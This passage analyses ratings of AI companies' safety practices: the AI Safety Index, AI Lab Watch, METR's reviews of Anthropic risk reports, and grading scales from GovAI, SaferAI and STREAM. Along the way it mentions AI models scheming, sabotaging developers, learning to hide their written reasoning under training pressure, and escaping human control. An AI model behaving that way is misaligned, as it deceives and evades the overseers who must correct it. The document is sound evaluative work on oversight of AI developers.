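Readers cannot tell which explanation is right, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential and the reviewers need not explain how they weighed the indicators. A C could mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that half gave an A and half an F. A company with a C- for governance can read the evidence and a summary of the comments, but it cannot work out how the panel arrived at the grade. In the Stanford index, a company can see which items it failed and dispute them one by one.

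Reviewers also seem to have applied the evidence unevenly. The sheets describe military work by several companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral, but the reviewers explicitly weighed it only for Anthropic, whose "questionable military engagements" they criticised. They may have counted it for the others without saying so, but nobody outside the panel can check. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts choose their own weights and keeping the grades consistent.

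The reviewers depend in turn on the staff who prepare the sheets. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the sheet lists a score of 0.00 for Google's model. Guessing at random among the test's three answers would score about 0.33, so the zero probably reflects a problem with the format of the model's answers. Google's average for that group of five tests, 0.87, excludes the zero. But Mistral's average of 0.67 includes a 0.14 on the same test, which is also well below chance. Without that score, Mistral's average would be about 0.8. A reviewer would have to redo the arithmetic to catch this inconsistency.

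### Poor disclosure or poor practice?

The institute says that because it relies on public information, it has difficulty distinguishing poor transparency from poor strategy and implementation. For example, it cannot assess how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. Several companies earned the Stanford index's point for describing such protection, but a description can earn that point and still lack the detail an expert needs to judge the protection. The institute adds that its method may undervalue things that are hard to document, such as a company's safety culture.

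Mistral says that it has a formal whistleblower policy and an anonymous reporting channel, but it has not published the policy. Because missing information counts as zero, its average for policy quality is 0.5 out of 10, even though the policy could be excellent. The reviewers also disagreed about how to interpret missing information. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that there were no reported cases of retaliation. All three companies got an F for governance.

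Answering the survey may therefore help a company's grade. The five companies that answered took the top five places. Meta, which Kulp described as the only American company not to answer in 2025, answered this time and rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI stopped answering and fell from fourth to seventh.

Other things changed too. Meta published a fuller safety framework, and reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of real people, including minors. Companies with better practices may also be more willing to answer. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, takes the higher response rate as a sign that the companies care, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

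### Objections from outside

Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several prominent panel members share its concerns. This could affect the grades, most obviously in Existential Safety. One reviewer in that category argued that interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, is inadequate as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". An expert with more confidence in that research might well have given Anthropic a higher grade than D+.

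The institute says it chose panel members without conflicts of interest, but accepts that their backgrounds shape their judgments. Those backgrounds probably have little effect on the ranking. Without the Existential Safety domain, Anthropic's recomputed average would rise from 2.55 to 2.80, but the top four companies would stay in the same order. There is also little sign of favouritism towards friends of the institute. Elon Musk supported it in its early years (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025), but his company xAI got an F.

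Most companies that responded publicly to the winter edition did not discuss its method. Google DeepMind said it would keep innovating on safety as its models improve. OpenAI, quoted by The American Bazaar, said it shares its safety frameworks, evaluations and research. xAI replied "Legacy media lies" in what appeared to be an automated response.

Mistral made a more specific objection to the summer edition, telling Axios that the index penalises companies that, like Mistral, release their models' weights. It said that businesses using its models can add whatever safety controls they need, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe.

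Mistral is partly right, because one indicator covers whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards, which is very hard to do once anyone can download the weights. But open models have an advantage on another indicator, where they are credited in the sheets with giving outside researchers "de facto deep access". Mistral also scored lower for reasons unrelated to open weights, since a company that releases its models can still publish a safety framework and answer a survey. Z.ai, which releases the weights of its best model, ranks above Alibaba Cloud and xAI, which keep theirs private.

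## How do individual reviewers judge whether a report supports its claims?

Some reviewers read a company's safety documents as an argument and ask whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Zach Stein-Perlman did this in 2025 with public documents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has since done it for Anthropic with access to confidential material.

### AI Lab Watch

Stein-Perlman also ran a scorecard, AI Lab Watch. The first version, from 2024, listed things that AI companies should do to make their systems safer and scored companies on them. Stein-Perlman redid the content from scratch for the May 2025 version, which groups the desired actions into seven categories. Actions and categories have weights, based on how important they currently are for safety and how much they reveal about a company. These are the scores on AI Lab Watch as of July 13, 2025, in per cent:

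| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27 | 44 | 29 | 32 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Boosting safety research | 14 | 68 | 56 | 37 | 28 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Misuse prevention | 12 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
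| Sharing risk information | 8 | 35 | 13 | 32 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Planning | 6 | 14 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted score | | 27 | 21 | 17 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

*Scheming* means that a model pretends to share its developer's aims while undermining safety measures to gain power.

The scores are low because Stein-Perlman compares companies with what extreme risks would require, not with normal practice. For security, Stein-Perlman judges whether a company is preparing to protect its models from the world's most capable hackers by the time AI greatly speeds up research. Readers can therefore infer little from Anthropic's 3% about whether an ordinary criminal could steal its models today.

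Stein-Perlman calls the weights and the scores on individual criteria "largely judgment calls", but the category weights matter little. If all seven categories counted equally, Anthropic would get about 26%, Google DeepMind 20% and OpenAI 15%. The main change in the ranking would be a tie between xAI and Meta, which gets most of its points for safety research. A reader who disagrees with the ranking would have to dispute the scores within the categories.

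According to the site, its author endorses "the words more than the numbers". In the replies to Stein-Perlman's announcement, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why, in that case, there were so many numbers. One of the site's designers answered that they help readers find the interesting text, usually where scores are very low or vary a lot. That is a reasonable use, but it doesn't answer the reader who asked what 37% means. OpenAI scored 37% for safety research in July, which meant it had earned 37% of the credit that Stein-Perlman assigned in that category, and someone else could have assigned the credit differently.

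Readers of the 2024 version had already questioned Stein-Perlman's choice of criteria. One thought the site concentrated on AI systems escaping human control and gave too little weight to biological weapons. Another pointed out that it penalised companies for releasing model weights even if they had carefully assessed the risks. He agreed that this was a flaw. Mistral later made a similar complaint about the AI Safety Index.

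A project that depends on one person can also end abruptly. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so the scores don't reflect anything companies have done since.

### Results without reasons

Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, published by AI Lab Watch in June 2025, critiques companies' reports without assigning scores. It covers the tests for dangerous abilities that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had reported. The models often seemed to perform well on these tests, and the companies usually did not explain why the results indicated safety.

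For example, OpenAI assessed its model o3 for biological risk and reported four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. On the first, o3 did so well that OpenAI described the test as "reaching saturation", meaning it was becoming too easy to be informative. On the other three, o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts.

OpenAI concluded that its models, including o3, were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". Being able to do so would have put them over the company's threshold for high risk, so OpenAI considered o3 close to the threshold but still below it.

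OpenAI reached this conclusion without explaining how it uses a test score to estimate how much a novice would benefit, or what score would have put o3 over the threshold. It may have had a good reason for the conclusion, since a model could answer written questions better than an expert and still be unable to guide a beginner through weeks of laboratory work. But OpenAI did not make that argument, and if it had, readers would have wanted to know what evidence could show that a model had crossed the threshold.

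OpenAI would earn the point on a yes/no item for whether its report compares the model with human experts, even though that comparison makes the report's conclusion hard to accept.

Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages", and supported this with results from six multiple-choice tests. It gave no human comparison, so readers could not tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than an expert, or thought it would be safe even if it was stronger.

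Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological abilities but that Claude Sonnet 4 did not reach the level of concern. It repeatedly noted that Sonnet was the less capable of the two, but a model can be less capable than a dangerous one and still be dangerous.

Stein-Perlman also compared Anthropic's report with its previous one. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had said that it no longer considered a biology test called LAB-Bench valid for ruling out dangerous abilities, because the model's scores were too high. In the Claude 4 report, Anthropic did not mention this and simply said that its models were below the threshold. Nobody would notice the omission from the new report alone, and probably nobody would have written a yes/no item for it in advance.

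Anthropic earned the Stanford index's point for risk evaluation with its Claude 4 results, but earning the point does not establish that those results justified the company's conclusion about Sonnet 4.

The other main complaint in the AI Lab Watch critique is that companies underestimate their models because of poor elicitation. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. Outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, and the result on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's own tests had not shown that its model lacked dangerous abilities, although it did lack them. Stein-Perlman says the examples are cherry-picked because companies publish too little for a systematic analysis.

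Some readers disagreed with the critique. One thought Anthropic's thresholds were defensible because current tests provide so little information about what models can do in real use. Another asked who gets to decide what counts as a good evaluation. That question matters more for the complaint about elicitation, where Stein-Perlman applies an outside standard, than for the complaint about missing reasons, because a company can explain how it interprets its own results without accepting anyone else's standards.

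### From missing abilities to safeguards

A company can argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability, or that the model is safe despite having it. By late summer 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities, so their safety claims now depended on safeguards against misuse and security against theft.

Stein-Perlman tracked the new claims on AISafetyClaims.org and found that Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent but incomplete evidence that their filters for dangerous answers were robust. Google DeepMind had revealed almost nothing about its filters. xAI said it had "deployed filters" without explaining what they were or how well they worked.

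Anthropic said it was protected against most attackers, including organised criminals, but its security standard excluded insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that process its models. Stein-Perlman objected that this exclusion probably covers many employees, and that an outsider might be able to hack one of them. Anthropic had added the exclusion just before it was due to meet the standard, and Stein-Perlman presumed it did so because it could not meet the old one.

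### METR's written reviews

METR reviews Anthropic's *risk reports*, which are separate from its model reports and set out the company's argument that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims in its argument about misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend). One is that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment, and four narrower claims support it. A reviewer can accept some of these claims and reject others, which is hard when a company publishes only results and a conclusion.

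METR judges each major claim separately and gives no overall score. It asks whether Anthropic explains the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees with the claim. The answers can differ, as they did in METR's May 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

Anthropic claimed there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research in any field. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools.

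The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 1% would have picked the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%, which is not very low. The question was also in a table labelled as covering abilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have steered people towards low answers.

Five of the 16 employees initially gave a different answer. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-ups, but it had read only summaries of them.

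METR also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning. Even if AI cannot do all of the research, it could run experiments and analyse results while humans choose the direction. That could speed up AI progress enough to create the dangers Anthropic was trying to rule out.

In its original review, METR (2026) counted the inaccurate summary of the survey as a significant problem with the information. In the updated version, METR assumes that Anthropic will correct the summary, and so rates the information as sufficient. The correction would not improve the survey itself, and METR still finds significant issues with the reasoning.

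METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion, because it had its own test results and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. A single grade for the document would combine the sound conclusion and the weak support for it, whereas METR could report each separately.

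In March, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on the risk of Opus 4.6 sabotaging its developers or users. It agreed that the risk was very low, though not negligible, but considered several of the supporting claims weak. Its confidence came partly from the model already having been in public use for weeks without major incidents. This evidence supports METR's conclusion well, but Anthropic could not have had it when it decided to release the model.

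### What access adds

Confidential access let METR find a problem that readers of the public documents could not have found. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on its model's written reasoning. Developers who penalise a model for what it writes may teach it to hide its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report as a result.

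Anthropic addressed other criticisms too. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR also wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees, but had interviewed only one by the time it published.

Companies don't often respond this visibly to outsiders' findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examines 179 significant findings by outside evaluators. For 154 of them (86%), it found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. The companies may have fixed some of the problems without saying so.

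The August 2026 risk report shows how much a public version can leave out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that an overall factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but "about 2" would have been more informative.

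METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thinks it is plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Verdicts that readers cannot check

Readers can check Stein-Perlman's critique against the companies' reports, but they must take much of METR's assessment on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but it says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another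 expert might have drawn different conclusions.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this kind of review as a substitute for publishing everything. Some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it has begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that outside verification is premature because companies do not yet make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra argues that safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment.

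METR also agrees terms with the company it reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic could also veto the May review, but it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if none appeared. For the November reviews, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

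The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company but is separate from its management, can also request an external review of the risk report. The Trust had not requested one for the August report, and Mowshowitz recommends that it do so next time.

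## What do graded scales show about companies' safety frameworks?

Companies publish their safety frameworks, so anyone can grade them, whereas METR's reviewers needed confidential material to judge Anthropic's risk reports. In 2024, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, proposed a set of letter grades for safety frameworks. SaferAI uses percentages. On either scale, a company can get partial credit for a vague or incomplete commitment, while a yes/no item has to give it full credit or none.

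### Letter grades for seven criteria

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, propose seven criteria, with 21 indicators to help graders apply them. The criteria fall under three questions:

- Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? Graders look at its *credibility* (the evidence that its measures would work) and its *robustness* (how well it allows for surprises and failed safeguards).
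- Will the company follow it? This covers *feasibility* (how hard the commitments are to meet), *compliance* (whether someone is responsible for them and someone else checks) and *empowerment* (whether the staff who carry them out have enough resources and independence).
- Can outsiders tell? This covers *transparency* and *external scrutiny*.

Each criterion gets a letter from A to F. Each letter describes how far the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room it leaves for improvement, and whether the effort behind it matches the stakes. A grade of C means that the framework satisfies the core of the criterion, has "notable areas for improvement", and shows effort "just short of commensurate with the stakes".

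These grades are judgments of adequacy because they compare a framework with the stakes, so a company could have the best framework in the industry and still get a D. Alaga and colleagues say, for example, that the ideal framework might rule out training any advanced model until someone can formally verify that it is safe. If so, a company that followed every current best practice would fall well short of an A for credibility.

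The three parts of a definition can also point to different grades. For example, a one-sentence framework promising never to train a model above a certain size might be very credible but take almost no effort to write. The definitions do not specify which part should decide the grade.

Alaga and colleagues illustrate the rubric with invented grades and leave grading real frameworks to others. They suggest surveying experts, ideally more than 20, or running a Delphi study, in which experts grade separately, discuss their reasons and can then change their grades. They also suggest an audit by people with access to confidential information, much like METR's reviews. They expect graders to have trouble telling the middle grades apart, and few people have the expertise to grade credibility.

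They also advise against combining the seven grades into one, partly because the criteria are not equally important. They write that a framework with Fs for credibility and robustness and As for the other five criteria "would not be praiseworthy". Yet it would average 2.86 on the Future of Life Institute's grade-point scale, higher than any company's overall score in the July 2026 AI Safety Index.

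In a footnote, they suggest multiplying the scores for the three questions instead of averaging them. Suppose one company scores 0.1 for effectiveness and 0.9 for the other two, while another scores 0.5 for all three. The first has the higher average (0.63 to 0.50), but the second has the higher product (0.125 to 0.081). The formula also multiplies each score by a weight, but this doesn't affect the ranking because it changes every company's product by the same factor. Graders who wanted effectiveness to count for more would have to raise its score to a power greater than 1.

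### Percentages for 65 criteria

SaferAI's first ratings, from 2024, used a scale from 0 to 5. Only a score above 4 counted as "strong" risk management, and according to *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, every company was far from it. The present version has 65 criteria, each scored at one of seven levels:

| Level | What the scorers found in the framework |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention of the criterion |
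| 10% | A bare acknowledgement with almost no detail |
| 25% | Partial coverage, with sparse detail |
| 50% | Moderate coverage and a structured approach, but important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail, with only minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including unusual cases |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

The levels are closer together at both ends of the scale. Stelling and colleagues explain that distinguishing a bare mention from no mention takes more precision than distinguishing two middling answers.

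The scores then go into weighted averages. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a scoring sheet from July of that year, uses the same criteria and shows the arithmetic. Anthropic got 50% for covering the risks known from research and 10% for explaining which risks it had left out. These count equally, so it got 30% for known risks. It got 0% for looking for unknown risks and 41% for risk modelling, which means working out step by step how a model could lead to harm. The three results have weights of 40%, 20% and 40%:

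0.4 × 30 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 41 = 28.4

Anthropic scored 28% for risk identification, one of four parts that each count for a quarter of the total score. The other three are risk analysis and evaluation (setting limits and measuring against them), risk treatment (safeguards and security) and risk governance (who decides and who checks).

In the December 2025 study, one researcher scored the first three parts and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores. Because they checked existing scores instead of scoring from scratch, the study has no agreement rate to compare with the 89% in the Stanford index. But Stelling and colleagues published the reasons for all 780 scores, with quotations from the frameworks, so a company or reader who disagrees can dispute them one by one, which isn't possible with the confidential grades in the AI Safety Index.

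The scorers read only the frameworks. In 2024 SaferAI also counted model reports and research papers, but it stopped because these may describe something a company did only once, and because large companies publish more of them. For example, Anthropic described in 2022 how it searched its models for unforeseen dangers, but it now gets credit for such a search only if it promises one in its framework.

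This change makes the editions hard to compare. MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) noted that Meta's score had risen from 14% to 22% in a year, but during that year SaferAI changed the evidence it used and Meta published a framework.

### Results for twelve companies

These are the scores from the December 2025 study, in per cent:

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
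|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33 |
| G42 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 24 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 | 20 |
| Microsoft | 7 | 13 | 28 | 25 | 18 |
| Amazon | 11 | 16 | 23 | 21 | 18 |
| xAI | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 16 |
| NVIDIA | 14 | 11 | 14 | 23 | 16 |
| Magic | 12 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| Naver | 7 | 7 | 8 | 18 | 10 |
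| Cohere | 7 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 8 |
| Median | 16 | 17 | 21 | 20 | 18 |
| Best score on every criterion | 47 | 39 | 54 | 75 | 54 |

G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, came third, and SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. The ranking differs somewhat from other ratings, with Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind.

The scores are low partly because SaferAI took its criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which have managed dangerous technology for decades. Stelling and colleagues call the benchmark aspirational. Anthropic's 34% therefore doesn't mean that the company has done a third of what is needed to make its models safe, or a third of what any AI company currently does.

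The last row of the table gives a better idea of what is possible now, because it describes an imaginary company that has copied any company's best-scoring provision on each criterion. This company would have G42's risk committee, OpenAI's safety advisory group, Anthropic's timetable for testing models and Amazon's description of its security. It would score 54%, while the median real company scores 18%. Since at least one company has already published each of these provisions, the others can't easily argue that publishing them is impossible.

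Keeping all of these commitments could be harder. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider the leading developers. They suggest that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. The 54% is probably also a little too high, because picking the highest of twelve scores on each criterion will tend to pick out any that are too generous.

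The imaginary company scores much higher on governance (75%) than on risk analysis (39%). Banks and nuclear operators have had risk committees and internal auditors for a long time, and an AI company can copy them. Perhaps nobody yet knows how to do some of the things SaferAI wants under risk analysis, such as showing that a given set of safeguards keeps the risk below a stated limit. A company therefore has less excuse for a low governance score.

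Some of the most useful results are the scores at or near zero, because a reader can accept them without having a view on what a 50% means. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Nine scored 0% for looking for previously unknown kinds of risk, and the other three scored no more than 10%.

### Three statements of risk tolerance

One criterion requires a company to state the most risk it will accept in each area. A description in words is enough. Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind received very different scores:

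- Meta got 75%. It lists "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent" in each area its framework covers. One is widespread economic damage through fraud and scams on a large scale.
- xAI got 50%. It gives a figure for misuse, namely more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. But it sets no tolerance for losing control of an AI system.
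- Google DeepMind got 10%. It refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened" or "severe", and it declines to set any limit for misalignment.

All three companies would pass a yes/no item on whether the framework mentions severe harm. If the item required a clear limit for every risk, xAI would fail along with Google DeepMind, even though xAI gives a figure that outsiders can hold it to. The graded scale gives xAI partial credit.

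The order is still debatable. Meta's version covers more, but "widespread" damage could mean one billion dollars or a hundred billion, so xAI's version would be easier to enforce where it applies.

All three omit how likely the harm would have to be. Stelling and colleagues want a risk tolerance to combine severity with probability, for example a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. They score this under a separate criterion, and no company got more than 10% on it.

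### Why "may" scores lower than "will"

Stelling and colleagues give less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will" because they think a framework should let outsiders examine a company's plans before a danger appears. If a company says it will pause development under certain conditions, outsiders can later ask whether the conditions arose and whether it paused. If it says only that it may consider pausing, it keeps its word whether or not it pauses.

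Two companies lost points in this way when they revised their frameworks during the study. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside teams try to break its safeguards. In the August version, it said only that it "may" give such teams unredacted copies of its publications. It also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately with "we may notify".

In one version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough, "will be updated through red-teaming" and new analysis of threats. In the next version, it wrote that the safety case "may be updated if deemed necessary". The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function".

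If a yes/no item covered only whether the framework mentions updating the safety case, Google DeepMind would get the point for both versions. If the item required a firm commitment to update it, the new version would get no point, just like a framework that never mentioned the subject.

Stelling and colleagues accept that hedged wording may suit one purpose of the frameworks, which is to help companies work out how to manage risks that nobody fully understands. They also recognise that public ratings could tempt companies to make strong promises for the sake of their reputation. California's law creates the opposite incentive, since a company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to use hedged wording such as "may".

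A company can also withdraw a firm promise, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. The study's 34% applies to the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which still contained that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that version on February 24, 2026, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the revision the most significant yet. Stelling and colleagues point out that Anthropic explained this change at length, while xAI and Google DeepMind did not do so for theirs.

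The scorers were not always strict about hedging. Four companies, including OpenAI and xAI, share the top score of 50% on whether they would stop development if their safeguards proved inadequate. OpenAI says it would "halt further development", but does not say whether it would withdraw a model already in use. xAI says it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". Under the study's own rule, xAI should probably have scored lower. Readers who saw only the scores would think the two promises were about equally strong.

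### A clear commitment can be a poor one

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that SaferAI's scorers check whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is good. This could matter for some of their results. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's figures are more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion. xAI seems far more cautious, but OpenAI scored at least as well on the criterion for describing a risk tolerance. The scorers were checking how clearly each company described its limit and how many risks it covered.

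Similarly, one of OpenAI's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches it when progress is sustained at five times the 2024 rate for several months. OpenAI stands out in the study for putting a number on this. Google DeepMind's earlier framework gave a doubling of the historical rate as an example, which would trigger a response much sooner. A safety expert might well consider a fivefold speed-up too late, but OpenAI gets credit for having a measurable threshold.

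A company can also earn credit for promising an outside audit and then hire auditors who lack the expertise or independence to find problems. Stelling and colleagues say scorers could detect this only with internal documents and data on whether safeguards work as intended.

Alaga and colleagues' credibility criterion covers whether a framework's measures would work, but a grader without access would often have to guess. SaferAI's scorers can answer their narrower question from the framework's text alone.

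### Detail and maturity

The scorers had only the text of the frameworks, though the level descriptions make this easy to forget. At 90%, for example, implementation "appears complete, robust, and mature". Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) described a score of 100% as meaning that a company had implemented its safeguards "in an exemplary fashion", which fairly summarizes the description of that level.

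Long, technical passages can earn high scores. Amazon got the best score for security measures, 74%, with nearly three pages that name its encryption standards and describe its infrastructure. A security expert can use this detail to check whether the measures suit the threat. But encryption is standard practice at any large cloud company, and naming the standard does not establish that Amazon could keep a determined government from stealing a model. Amazon also got the highest score, 50%, on a separate criterion about proving that the measures are sufficient.

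Stelling and colleagues reply that companies should document these practices publicly, so a low score probably means that the framework, taken at face value, describes inadequate risk management. This is reasonable, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the risk management is adequate, so SaferAI's ratings identify weak frameworks more reliably than strong ones.

### Where one level ends and the next begins

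Stelling and colleagues concede that the line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is not always clear. Even the line between 0% and 10% can be unclear. xAI wrote that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", without saying which. That sounds like a bare acknowledgement, which would score 10%, but the scorers gave it 0% for security measures.

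Some scores changed within months. In July, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) gave Anthropic 25% for naming people responsible for each risk and 75% for its emergency procedures. The December study gave it 50% for both. The July scorers may have read a version of Anthropic's framework from before its May revision, or they may have judged the same text differently from the December scorers.

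These changes affect two of the four criteria on decision-making, which counted equally in July. If they still counted equally in December, the changes cancel out and Anthropic averaged 44% both times. A company's overall score may therefore be more reliable than its score on any one criterion, because errors in opposite directions partly offset each other. Averaging would not correct for a scorer who was consistently generous or strict.

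### Is 50% twice as good as 25%?

The levels are in a clear order, but SaferAI chose the distances between them. It could have made "moderately addressed" worth 40% or 60% without changing what the level means. A framework that gets 50% on a criterion is better on that criterion than one that gets 25%, but the descriptions don't establish that it is twice as good.

This matters when someone averages the scores. On the four decision-making criteria in the December study, Anthropic scored 50%, 0%, 75% and 50%, an average of 44%. Microsoft scored 75%, 0%, 75% and no more than 10%, an average of at most 40%. If SaferAI had assigned 35% to the middle level instead of 50%, Anthropic's average would fall to 36%, while Microsoft's would stay at 37.5% or more. Microsoft would then be ahead, with no change to either company's framework or to how the scorers read them.

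The same applies to the statement that the imaginary company's 54% is triple the median. The gap would be large under most sensible choices of numbers, but the exact ratio depends on the numbers SaferAI chose. It does not mean that the company has three times as many safety practices or a third of the risk. Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI also depends on those numbers, and it is too small to support much of a conclusion.

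A scale with fewer levels would require fewer of these choices. STREAM, for instance, has only one level between no credit and full credit.

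## What does partial credit show about the evaluation sections of model reports?

STREAM scores one part of a model report, the section on tests for chemical and biological dangers. McCaslin and colleagues list 28 criteria, and a report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each. Version 1 covers only *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks used to score a model. It leaves out studies of how well people do with a model's help, and exercises in which experts probe a model for dangerous answers.

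The criteria fall into six groups:

- Threat relevance (3): the danger the test bears on, the scores that would be worrying or reassuring, and a sample question.
- Construction and scoring (9): the number and format of the questions, the origin of the answer key, and the marking.
- Elicitation (3): the version of the model, the safeguards that were on, and the methods testers used to get the best out of it.
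- Performance (3): the scores, their margins of error, and results under other conditions.
- Baseline (5): how human experts did on the same test, or the reason for leaving them out and a substitute.
- Interpretation (5): the conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, likely improvements in the next few months, the time staff had to consider the results, and any disagreements among them.

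Some criteria are alternatives. Three apply if people mark the answers and three others if an AI model does, but neither set applies to a multiple-choice test. Three baseline criteria apply if developers compare the model with people, and two apply if they don't. As a result, normally at most 23 criteria apply to a single test.

The criteria cover only how tests are reported, so a report can meet the standard even if its tests are badly flawed, as long as it gives readers enough information to find the flaws.

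### The minimum and the full standard

Each criterion has a minimum, which earns half a point, and further elements for the full point. These are the two levels for elicitation methods:

| Subject | Minimum (half a point) | Also needed for the full point |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | A brief description | How testers developed the prompts, with examples if possible |
| Sampling | The method, such as taking the best of five answers | Settings such as temperature, which controls randomness |
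| Tools, such as web search | Whether the model had any | Which ones |
| Scaffolding (software that helps a model work through a task) | Whether testers used any | What it consisted of |
| Extra training for the test | Whether there was any | The data or methods |
| Limits on time or length | Nothing | What they were |

A report gets the half point only if it contains everything in the minimum, and details from the last column can't make up for a gap. A developer could publish every prompt and setting, leave out whether the model had tools, and get no credit. The rule for the full point is looser, since "all or most" of the further details are enough.

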